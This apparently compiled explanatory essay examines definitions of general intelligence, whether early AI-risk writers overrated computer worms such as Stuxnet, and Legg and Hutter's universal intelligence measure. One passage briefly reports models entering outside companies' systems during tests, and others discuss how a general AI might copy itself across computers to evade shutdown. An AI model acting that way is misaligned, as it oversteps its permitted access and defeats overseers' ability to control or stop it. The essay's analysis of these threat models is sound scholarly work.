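# General intelligence, and the charge that early AI-risk arguments underestimated it

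## Narrow programs, general intelligence and the dispute about early AI-risk arguments

General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to handle many different kinds of problems, including new ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. AI researchers call a machine that has it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they have never agreed on what such a machine must be able to do. The first generation of warnings that AI could be dangerous appeared roughly between 2000 and 2017. Some critics say the people who gave those warnings treated simple automated programs, such as computer viruses, as if they came close to human reasoning. How fair this criticism is depends heavily on how one defines general intelligence.

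### Breadth and level

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any human, but it can do only arithmetic. A person of no particular talent can cook passably, find the way around a strange town and pick up a new card game in an evening. Few people would call the calculator the more intelligent of the two, though it is far better at arithmetic. Breadth, or how many kinds of task a system can do, is separate from level, or how well it does them. George Musser makes the same distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), an article for Scientific American. Musser calls calculators "superhuman but narrow" and describes the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as "barely articulate" but general.

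Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned the distinction between narrow and general systems into a grid called Levels of AGI in *Position*. A system counts as narrow if it does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Levels compare a system's performance with that of people and, above the lowest levels, with that of adults who already have the relevant skill. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it. The grid's examples date from September 2023, and those for general systems are now badly out of date.

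| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none given | calculator software, compiler | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
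| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Stockfish, a chess program, is at the bottom right of the narrow systems, and no human plays better. The early chatbots are near the start of the general systems, but neither they nor Stockfish are simply ahead of the other. A calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, which should put it in the last row, but Morris and colleagues class it as software that is not AI, in a row with no performance threshold. Anyone using the scale therefore has to decide whether a program belongs on it before asking how intelligent the program is, and the thresholds don't help with that decision. The same difficulty comes up with computer viruses.

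The grid's two columns for generality may also be too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid in 2025 for making generality a yes-or-no property and proposed five degrees of it, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This seems right as far as it goes, since no actual mind can handle everything and a system that handles forty kinds of task is broader than one that handles three.

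Counting the tasks a system can do is still an incomplete measure of its breadth, because the breadth that matters includes tasks nobody built it to do. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, imagines a team combining many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI" that is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI concedes that this also describes most people, but says the Kludge AI would lack the ability to tackle more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary environments and to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

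A narrow program is software that performs a fixed task or small set of tasks, however well, and cannot take on others. AGI is a machine that has general intelligence, often but not always at the human level. Human-level AI does about as well as people across the range of things people can do. Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, proposed one way to test for this. His "employment test" requires AI programs to have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely.

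Superintelligence is a higher level still. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that far outdoes people at thinking in nearly every field that matters. This definition excludes a chess engine, however strong. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, pointed out in a lecture that such a definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in single ones, from arithmetic to chess.

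### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper warning about future arms races. He meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They had to be able to replace people in jobs such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious.

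Few people noticed, and the phrase was later invented again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". That title seemed too controversial, so he wrote to friends asking for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

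The main alternative was "strong AI", which Goertzel and Pennachin disliked because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed an unkind name for something like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Goertzel also liked that the new term recalled the g factor, the statistical factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He still had doubts about the word "general", because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

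The definition in the resulting book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. It does not mention human beings, whereas Gubrud had used the human brain as the standard of comparison. The term has therefore had two meanings almost from the beginning, breadth alone and breadth at the human level, and people have shifted between them ever since.

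MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, also from 2013, treats "human-level AI" and "AGI" as interchangeable and explains its preference for "AGI" by saying that many AI researchers reacted badly to talk of a human level but had no objection to the contrast between narrow and general. Companies later introduced other standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is a demanding economic test. Press reports in December 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A profit figure seems to have little to do with the ability to cope with new kinds of problem.

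The meaning of "AGI" had changed again by September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its model Astra had brought AGI or made it imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Agüera y Arcas takes the older view that generality is what defines AGI, and dates it to the arrival of language models. Musser concludes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Anyone reading an AI-risk warning from 2005 or 2014 therefore has to ask which meaning the writer intended.

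### The early arguments

The early AI-safety debates descend from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published decades earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

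The definition requires superiority in everything, but the argument uses only the ability to design machines. If that ability could exist by itself, a fairly narrow program might set off the process, but if designing intelligent machines draws on most of what people know and can do, only a general system could. Good's argument doesn't settle which is true, and much of the later disagreement about AI risk concerns this question.

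The debates ran from about 2000 to 2017. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, opened them to a wide public in 2000 with an article in Wired that led to talk of restricting the technologies it discussed. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of many designs would tend to acquire resources, whatever their goals, and used a chess-playing robot as an example. Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence*, a best-seller according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Popular warnings in this period ranged from press coverage of a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California to public statements by Elon Musk and other well-known figures up to 2017.

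### The charge

The narrow form of the charge is that these arguments rank computer viruses and similar programs as nearly intelligent. A sentence in Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) fits this description quite well. He calls modern computer viruses "a subset of very low capability malevolent AIs", which puts a virus on the same scale as a machine that might overpower humanity. The paper came after the main debates, but Yampolskiy had been writing on the subject since at least 2014.

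It also puts the virus at the bottom of that scale. The remark is a reply to the objection that people could always switch off a dangerous AI, and it points to harmful software already in circulation that can be hard to switch off. That is true whether or not viruses reason. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy describes the AI software of the day as subhuman in general intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who are better known, were more careful still. In a chapter on the ethics of AI, they report near-universal agreement among AI professionals that AI falls short of human capabilities in some critical sense, even though programs had beaten people at chess and in other specific domains. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but not checkers. A loose comparison with viruses is therefore not enough to support the narrow charge.

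The broader and more serious charge is that the early arguments underestimated what general intelligence requires. A prediction by Good is some evidence for it. MIRI notes that Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of Grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" ultra-intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but ultra-intelligence did not follow. Wilks made the related complaint that Bostrom called AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes.

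The Singularity Institute, however, said openly that it did not know how to build the AI it feared. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades. They cited the optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, as an infamous underestimate of the difficulty, and they expected progress to depend more on new insight than on faster hardware. Three years later MIRI retold the story of chess, including Good's remark, as a lesson in humility. If the broad charge is that these people thought AGI was easy, their own texts are evidence against it.

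A critic can reply that admitting a problem is hard is different from describing it correctly. MIRI's working definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly how well an agent can bring the world into line with its preferences across many domains, allowing for the resources it uses. MIRI quotes with approval the engineer James Albus's demand that a definition of intelligence should cover everything from an insect to Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible. A virus has a place on such a scale, so calling it a very low capability AI is unremarkable. But if general intelligence is an ability a system either has or lacks, then a virus and the best chess engine both lack it, and it is a mistake to rank them below humans on a single scale. The broad charge is strongest on this second view.

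The same thing happens with claims about current systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper compared evidence from 2024 and 2025 against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing or on the efficient learning of new skills did not, and an economic definition could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The scoring was one person's judgment, so the exact pattern deserves limited weight. But the results differ because the definitions measure different things, and more data about the systems would not make them agree.

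Two narrow programs, a worm and a chess engine, are useful test cases for each definition. A worm copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help, and popular writing often calls it a virus. It has almost no skill, but it acts on machines its author has never seen and against people who are trying to remove it, so someone who judges intelligence by how much trouble a program can cause may overrate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the strongest chess engine of 2024 a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which estimates playing strength from results. The engine is highly skilled at chess but has no effect on anything outside the game, so someone who judges intelligence by level of skill may overrate it.

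## What computer worms show about machine intelligence

### How a worm works

A worm running on one computer looks for other computers it can reach and checks whether any of them has a particular weakness, usually a mistake in widely used software. If a computer has the weakness, the worm uses it to copy itself onto that machine and start the copy, which then repeats the same steps. Nobody has to open a file or press a key. Because every copy makes more copies, a worm can reach a great many machines within days. Many worms also carry a payload, which is additional instructions for what to do on arrival, such as stealing data or damaging equipment.

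Stuxnet, which came to light in June 2010, is a good example because so many people have studied it. Kushner (2013), in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, gives its size as 500 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs taken with a phone. According to Van Dine (2016), it was designed to quietly take over industrial control systems and break the fragile, outdated centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. *The Sandworm Strikes*, Book and Film Globe's review of Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, quotes him as writing that Stuxnet infected computers in more than a hundred countries. Its makers had designed it to release its payload only at Natanz, so on machines elsewhere it did little besides spread.

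Stuxnet checked the equipment it found against a description its makers had written into it, and released the payload only if the two matched, though from outside that restraint can look like judgment. The hard part was writing the description. In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that Stuxnet and two other cyberweapons of the period, Flame and Gauss, all showed that their makers had very precise information about their targets. Stuxnet also used four flaws then unknown to the makers of the affected software, each of which might have sold for $100,000.

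A worm's author decides in advance which weaknesses it will try, how it will recognise a target and what it will do there. When circumstances change in a way the author did not foresee, the worm carries on as before. If a computer's owner repairs those weaknesses, the worm cannot read the repaired program and look for another way in. If the engineers at Natanz had replaced their control equipment with a different make, Stuxnet would have gone on searching for the old one.

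The intelligence needed to adapt Stuxnet came from people rather than from the worm itself. Eric Byres, a security expert whose team spent months analyzing Stuxnet, told the radio station KALW (2012) that its creator made several attempts on Iran's nuclear facilities before one succeeded, and that each change made the worm more likely to spread beyond its target. Between attempts, someone had to find out what had gone wrong, form an idea of why, and write something different.

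Some worms change as they spread, by scrambling their own code so that security software fails to recognise them or by fetching new instructions over the internet, as Conficker did after it appeared in late 2008. But scrambling produces only variations that the worm's author has allowed for, and a person has to write the new instructions.

People have drawn three conclusions from computer worms in arguments about AI. The first is that worms already have a place on the scale of intelligence, some way below people. The second is that software can be very hard to remove once it has been released. The third is that some people will build harmful software if they can. The second and third don't depend on worms having any intelligence, so the charge that early AI-risk arguments mistook viruses for near-human reasoners applies mainly to the first.

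### Ranking worms as intelligent

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, brought researchers to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's page on the panel lists nineteen attendees, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. The meeting was private, and no account of it was public until July, when The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009).

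The article opens with a robot that can recharge itself, computer viruses "that no one can stop", and armed drones. It then lists technologies the scientists had cited as examples, including worms and viruses that "defy extermination" and so, according to the article, have arguably reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

The weak point is the word "thus", because something can be hard to exterminate without being intelligent, as dandelions are. A cockroach can cross a kitchen it has never seen, find food there, run from a moving shadow and learn to avoid a place where something hurt it. A computer worm does nothing comparable. Worms are hard to exterminate because they copy themselves faster than people clean up computers, and bacteria survive in much the same way without a nervous system. The number of surviving copies reflects how well a program spreads and how badly people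 look after their machines, so it doesn't show what any one copy can work out.

The source of the phrase is also unclear. The newspaper attributes the examples to the scientists as a group and puts only the word "cockroach" in quotation marks, so the comparison may come from a panellist, the reporter, or both. The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, published an interim report a month later. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) does not use the phrase or place existing worms on any scale of intelligence.

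The chairs discussed worms under shorter-term challenges, where they considered whether criminals or hostile governments might use advances in AI for malevolent ends. To their knowledge, nobody had yet done so. Worms had been causing damage for two decades by then, so the chairs can't have been counting them as malevolent uses of AI. They predicted only that future malware, meaning harmful software of any kind, "might leverage richer learning and reasoning", and that AI methods might one day learn about particular people and organisations over a long period and then act against them in secret. They recommended starting defensive research before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

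Horvitz and Selman report that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control, though some panellists recommended more research to define "intelligence explosion" better. The panel also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The newspaper similarly reports that the scientists thought they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it quotes Horvitz comparing the excitement about superintelligent machines to religious belief in the Rapture. Many AI researchers have grown more worried since, but most of those at Asilomar in 2009 thought the warnings overblown. The best-known ranking of worms therefore comes from a meeting of sceptics, or from a journalist writing about them, and is poor evidence of what the people giving the warnings believed.

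Six years later, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) made a firmer case in a military journal. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* urged the US Department of Defense to set up a working group on AI and what they called goal-driven agents. They began with "adversarial-type technology", which works against human interests without human control. They wrote that the worms I Love You, Code Red and MyDoom and the security bug Heartbleed came close to this, and that Stuxnet could meet some of the requirements of "dangerous autonomous pseudo-intelligence". They then asked what would happen if such technologies could adapt better, competed with people, and rapidly became more sophisticated than their developers, and so than everyone else.

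Those questions go from a worm to a superintelligence with no account of what someone would have to add to the first to get the second. Heartbleed, one of the examples, was a mistake in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read data they should not have seen. It had no goal and took no action. All it shares with Stuxnet is that both did damage, which is a bad measure of intelligence. One of the article's definitions also seems to exclude worms. Eshelman and Derrick describe an autonomous system as one whose designer "has not predetermined the responses to every condition", but Stuxnet's designers had carefully specified its responses. Their looser definition of an autonomous agent requires only that it operate without direct human intervention, so it covers thermostats as well as worms.

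They deserve some credit for caution, since they use the term "pseudo-intelligence" and write elsewhere in the article that even ordinary AI was generally thought not to exist "in any measurable way". They are also right, regardless of the ranking, that a machine needs no hostility or political agenda to do harm. Worms disrupted economies and defence departments with only the simple goals people had given them.

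Yampolskiy's description of viruses as very low capability AIs belongs with these examples. The history of worms suggests that better worms would not gradually close the gap between a worm and a person, although all such rankings make that gap look like a matter of degree. Stuxnet was far more elaborate than I Love You because people put far more of their own knowledge into it. On this evidence, more sophisticated worms need more human intelligence behind them.

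### Software that is hard to remove

The remark about computer viruses that comes closest to mainstream AI-risk arguments is by Viktoriya Krakovna, then a researcher in AI and statistics at Harvard. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) first distinguishes the narrow systems of the day from general AI, which many experts expected around 2050. It then gives six reasons why general AI would be dangerous even if an intelligence explosion were impossible.

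Krakovna mentions viruses only in the sixth reason, that containment is hard. She argues that a general AI with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, and would then be difficult or impossible to shut down. She adds that "this is a serious problem even with present-day computer viruses".

The argument depends on the word "even". People already struggle to get rid of computer viruses, which understand nothing about the attempts to remove them, so they would struggle more with a program that did understand. This works only if viruses are stupid, since the comparison would have been much weaker if Krakovna had thought they could reason almost as well as people. Their cleverness might then have been what made them hard to remove. The passage therefore shows the opposite of what the charge claims.

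Krakovna argues in the same way about unintended consequences. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to try to make a configurable circuit board produce a regular oscillating signal. The algorithm instead turned the board into a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. If a narrow program can surprise its designers like this, she reasons, a more powerful and more opaque one would probably surprise them in worse ways.

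It is unclear how far the comparison with worms applies to AI. Stuxnet took up 500 kilobytes and could run on ordinary office computers. Krakovna herself expects large AI systems to run on computing clusters or in the cloud, and reasonably argues that this would make it difficult to keep them off the internet. But it also means that most of the thousands of computers such a system broke into would be unable to run a copy of it. The most capable models still need racks of specialised chips, whose owners would probably notice unauthorised use. The objection is weaker for smaller models, which run on much cheaper equipment. It also doesn't rule out an AI that stays where it is and spreads small programs to do its work.

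The documentary film-maker James Barrat discussed Stuxnet at greater length in the penultimate chapter of *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book warning general readers about superintelligence. A reader's detailed account, *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat*, lists the lessons he drew: software can wreck physical equipment, someone could aim Stuxnet at another target such as the electricity grid, and people controlled Stuxnet poorly even though their only competitors were other people.

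This last lesson is Krakovna's point about containment, supported by a real escape. Byres says of one version of Stuxnet that "it got out of the box", even though its makers had far more money and skill than most. The worm spread where they did not want it to, but its payload seems to have stayed confined to its target, as they had intended. A worm's behaviour is fixed, which helps to explain the difference. Designers could not count on the same protection with a system that chose its own means, so Stuxnet may be a more reassuring example than a general AI would be.

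### People who write harmful software

Barrat's remark that someone could replace the target is about what people could do with the worm. A worm built to break centrifuges will not switch to power stations by itself. A programmer would have to study the new equipment and rewrite the part of the code that attacks it. The worry is that this work is easier now that a working example is in circulation.

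People disagreed about how much easier it was. A sentence from Barrat's book, quoted by readers on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, puts the cost of a terrorist attack on the US electrical grid after Stuxnet at about a million dollars. The industrial security specialist Ralph Langner had suggested a similar figure three years earlier. In *Stuxnet logbook, Oct 4 2010, 1100 hours MESZ* (2010), he guessed that Stuxnet cost several million dollars to develop, in the upper seven digits. He supposed that the next such weapon might sell for less than a million on the black market, since others could copy much of the design. Langner was assuming a price for the sake of argument, whereas Barrat stated his figure without qualification.

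Bellovin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same worm. He reasoned that if reaching one well-defended plant took four undisclosed flaws and detailed knowledge of its equipment, serious attacks are harder than some people claim, and he doubted that bored teenagers could start a cyberwar. Both views can be right, because copying a design saves the work of inventing it but doesn't provide new flaws or knowledge of a different target, which were among the hard parts.

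Neither side's argument depends on the worm being intelligent. Barrat himself seems not to have thought it was, since he says in *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017) that "intelligent malware is on its way". He told Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that the new idea in his book was that people would misuse AI in the years before it reached human level, through mistakes and criminal applications. This is a claim about human conduct, and it could be true even if AI never reached human level.

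Stephen Hawking gave the shortest and best-known version of this argument in a 2017 interview with Wired. He said he feared that AI might replace humans altogether. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* and Galeon's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* both quote his next remark as "If people design computer viruses, someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself." He added that this would be a new form of life that outperforms humans.

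In that sentence, Hawking uses viruses as evidence that some people will release a self-copying program knowing it will do harm, and he infers that somebody will do the same with self-improving AI. Both halves of the sentence mention programs that replicate, but he doesn't mean that viruses will develop into the new form of life, since the subjects of the two halves are "people" and "someone."

The gap in the inference is that releasing a dangerous AI takes ability as well as willingness, which is not the gap the charge describes. A programmer with modest skill can write a virus, but in 2017 nobody knew how to write an AI that could improve itself until it outperformed people. Plenty of people would presumably be willing to rob the Bank of England, but we can infer little from that about how often it happens. The existence of viruses supports the claim that someone would release a dangerous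 AI if people were able to make one, but it is no evidence about whether they will be able to.

The sceptics at Asilomar shared this concern about human conduct with Barrat and Hawking. The New York Times reported that the sceptics gave particular attention to criminals who might exploit AI systems as soon as they were developed. One of their examples was a speech program that could pass for a human being.

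### What the critics objected to

Critics of these writers mostly objected to things other than the comparison with viruses. Mind Matters' *Are we risking a planetary AI intelligence explosion?* (2019) reprinted Krakovna's passage on containment, including the part on viruses, and invited three computer specialists to respond. None of them objected to the comparison. Jonathan Bartlett answered that the real danger was mistaking statistical output for knowledge. Brendan Dixon objected that the worries presupposed general AI, towards which he saw little or no progress, and that they distracted from present harms such as biased hiring software. Eric Holloway thought that AI was probably near its peak because improvements in hardware were running out, a forecast that has held up poorly.

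*Our Final Invention* (2014), a blogger's review of Barrat's book, finds him more convincing on the dangers of superintelligence than on how soon it might come. The reviewer accuses him of hyping advances and playing down how hard AGI is to build. Barrat compares the brain's complexity with that of the weather systems and nuclear explosions that supercomputers model, and the reviewer replies that modelling something is different from reproducing it. Allison Berke makes a similar complaint about Barrat and Bostrom in her review, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She writes that they describe narrow technologies, such as digital assistants and face recognition, "only to bolster the case" that full AI is close.

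Berke's complaint is serious and resembles the broad charge that early writers underestimated what general intelligence requires. But it concerns the use of narrow programs as signs of progress, and her examples do not include worms. Sympathetic readers also distinguished narrow AI from general intelligence. An unpaid adviser to MIRI who reviewed *Our Final Invention* in *Scientific American* wrote that narrow AI was "not the big transformative concern".

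The closest thing to the virus charge in these exchanges comes from an online forum thread called *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, which asked for the most convincing arguments against AI risk. One participant suggested that an AI could wipe out humanity without being able to improve itself, and that it might be just a "200 IQ Stuxnet" that attacked critical infrastructure. Another replied that anything with a real IQ is already an AGI.

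That reply correctly identifies the mistake. An IQ score summarises performance on many kinds of mental task, and Stuxnet could attempt none of them. A Stuxnet with an IQ of 200 would be a general intelligence that happens to attack computers, and still calling it Stuxnet hides how much has been added. But this was one commenter correcting another on a forum where many people took AI risk seriously, so it doesn't show that the main arguments rested on the confusion.

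### Attacks directed by general models

Another forum post, *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, puts the question more carefully. It imagines a virus that, unlike a worm, can read the programs on a computer, follow how they handle input from the internet and work out how to exploit them. It then asks how much smarter than existing viruses such a program would have to be to threaten the whole planet. This allows for the possibility of a machine that is better than people at computer security without being generally intelligent.

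The ability to read unfamiliar code and find its flaws arrived in general models, which can also write essays and answer questions about medicine. Nobody produced it by making worms gradually more elaborate. When an attack fails, such a model can suggest why and write a different one, which is some of the work that Stuxnet's makers had to do between attempts. The program that copies itself may still be simple, with the intelligence in the model that directs it.

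According to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025), a British start-up called Goldilock predicted in January 2025 that within two years malware would be able to work its way through networks as Stuxnet did, while automatically adapting to each system to avoid detection. Goldilock sells protection for critical infrastructure, so it had a commercial interest in the forecast.

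General models that can do this work give more reason to fear misuse, as Barrat, Hawking and the Asilomar panel all did. They also give some support to Barrat's worry about falling costs, since a model can now supply part of the expertise that Bellovin thought would keep most attackers out. They do not support the claim that worms were an early stage of intelligence.

A criminal who attacks computers with a model's help still directs the attack. A system that keeps operating after its makers have lost control of it is a harder case, and models have already entered outside companies' systems during tests without anyone intending it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous AI cyberweapons built for military use are a credible route to catastrophe. It proposes political agreements, defensive AI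 and infrastructure that can fall back on non-digital equipment. It also complains that people who warn about AI risk have paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of such weapons. This is almost the opposite of the charge that early writers made too much of computer viruses.

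## General intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Early AI-safety writers most often defined intelligence by results. Under this definition, an agent (anything that takes actions) is more intelligent the better it achieves goals across many different settings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, worked out his own version. Both versions put worms, insects, chess engines, people and superintelligences on one scale.

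### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." Under this definition, reasoning, planning and learning matter only because they help an agent achieve more goals. The definition mentions no particular language, senses or body, because they wanted to measure people, dogs, flies and robots in the same way.

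In the formal version of this definition, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns a reward depends on the environment, so in practice the agent may have to win a game, solve a puzzle or find food. Animal training works the same way, since a dog always wants the treat and the trainer decides which trick earns it. The measure is therefore purely instrumental, meaning that it assesses skill in reaching a goal and not the goal itself. That fits well with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

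In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are strongly biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess, while a player with a fixed rule will go on losing. Agents that learn therefore tend to do better across many environments, even though the definition doesn't mention learning.

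Legg and Hutter could not give all environments equal weight, because an agent's overall score has to combine its results in infinitely many of them. Equal weights would also be a problem because of the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly the result that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for following this principle. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

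For simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A long irregular string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

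- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, including those with an element of chance.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
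- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.

Success in one environment adds little to this sum. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who missed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer given the first twelve rounds. For the same reason, Stuxnet's success at Natanz is very little evidence of its intelligence on this measure.

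AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It first treats each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. After every observation, it raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It then calculates the average reward each possible course of action would bring and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can carry out these calculations in full, so nobody can build AIXI, but Legg and Hutter present it as the perfect theoretical artificial intelligence.

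### The choice of reference machine

A toy example shows how the sum works and where it is fragile. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist gets the full reward in A and none in B or C, while a generalist gets 0.6 of the full reward in each.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Specialist's share of score | Generalist's share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
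| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.075 |
| C | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist wins narrowly because A has so much of the weight. Now suppose A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 2. The specialist's score drops to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.244. The generalist now scores almost twice as high, although neither agent has changed. If the specialist had been good only at C, it would have scored 0.031. A chess engine is in roughly that position, since it takes a fairly long program to specify the rules of chess.

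The values of K can change in this way because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter define K relative to a particular universal computer, called the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most that program's length to K. This difference hardly matters for many purposes, but in the formula each bit added to K halves an environment's weight. A translation program of only 100 bits could therefore change that weight by a factor of about a million trillion trillion.

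Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect could be. They constructed a reference machine that gives a great deal of weight to one environment, which looks normal as long as the agent follows some chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it receives no reward again.

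An AIXI built on this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so, because deviating looks disastrous. It never tries anything else, so it never discovers that the danger was imaginary. If its task is to predict a string of zeros and ones, and the policy gets every third digit right and the others wrong, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

It follows that some versions of AIXI score almost as low as possible when an ordinary reference machine sets the weights. Conversely, Leike and Hutter prove that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. Stuxnet, a computer worm, is such an agent, so some reference machine would give it almost the highest possible intelligence score.

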